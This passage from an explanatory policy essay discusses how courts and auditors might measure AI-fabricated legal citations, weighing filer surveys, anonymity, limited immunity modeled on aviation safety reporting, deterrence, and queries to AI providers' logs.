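Auditors could ask the people who prepared the sampled filings whether they used AI, which model they used and what they corrected. They would have to ask everyone in the sample, because a letter sent only to some would amount to an accusation. To protect respondents, they could replace names with a code for the type of filer and whether the filing contained a fabrication.

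If 95 filings contain fabrications and 30% of the filers reply, the auditors would have only about 28 answers. If half of those name ChatGPT, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, even if the people who replied are typical. More detailed codes also weaken anonymity, because only one lawyer in a particular court and year may have filed a fabricated citation.

Many filers would still have a reason to lie. Cronkite News (2025) describes a Denver lawyer who denied using AI, then accepted a 90-day suspension after investigators found texts to a paralegal in which he wrote that, "like an idiot", he hadn't checked ChatGPT's work. A lawyer in his position won't admit that to an auditor if a disciplinary office can obtain the answer.

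Courts could promise not to use the answers to punish anyone. NASA's long-running Aviation Safety Reporting System is a model for this in US aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing reports with the regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and under certain conditions the regulator can still punish a violation it learns about another way. Courts could likewise protect honest answers about careless mistakes without protecting lawyers who lie to a judge.

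The main objection to immunity is that it weakens deterrence. If a lawyer has a 5% chance of being caught and fined $5,000, the expected fine is only $250 per fabrication, so removing it gives up little deterrence. But the loss grows as detection improves, and some lawyers might check their filings less if they could always escape punishment by confessing later. Limiting immunity to the survey answers avoids most of this problem, because the court could still punish errors it found independently. Immunity wouldn't protect lawyers from angry clients or damaged reputations, so some would stay silent anyway.

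Auditors also have to decide what to do about the fabrications they find. If they tell the judge, filers will see the audit as an investigation and may refuse to answer questions. If they don't, someone could lose a case because of a precedent that doesn't exist. Auditing only closed cases makes this decision less urgent, but some litigants might have grounds to reopen a judgment, and the results would apply to older models.

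Announcing an audit could change the rate it is meant to measure. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a 2011 paper by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, describes a Danish experiment in which people who had been through a random tax audit reported more income the following year. More careful filing would benefit a court, but a researcher's first audit should cover filings made before anyone knew about it.

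### Provider logs

AI companies' logs could show which model produced a fabrication and what the user changed before filing. But they contain clients' secrets and lawyers' strategies. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that a federal judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT data under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. If filers expected auditors to read their chats, some would switch to models that run on their own computers, where their AI use would be even harder to see.

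A narrower search would not require giving auditors access to the chats. Auditors could send an AI company the fabricated citations they had found, and the company could report only how many appeared in each model's answers before the filing date. An invented case name with a volume and page number is distinctive enough that a match would be strong evidence that the citation came from that model. The count would miss deleted chats, and companies have little reason to volunteer numbers that make their products look bad.

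To turn those matches into failure rates, the company would also have to estimate how many court documents each model had helped draft. OpenAI has already published an estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who discuss suicide in a given week, which is a comparable figure on a far more sensitive subject.
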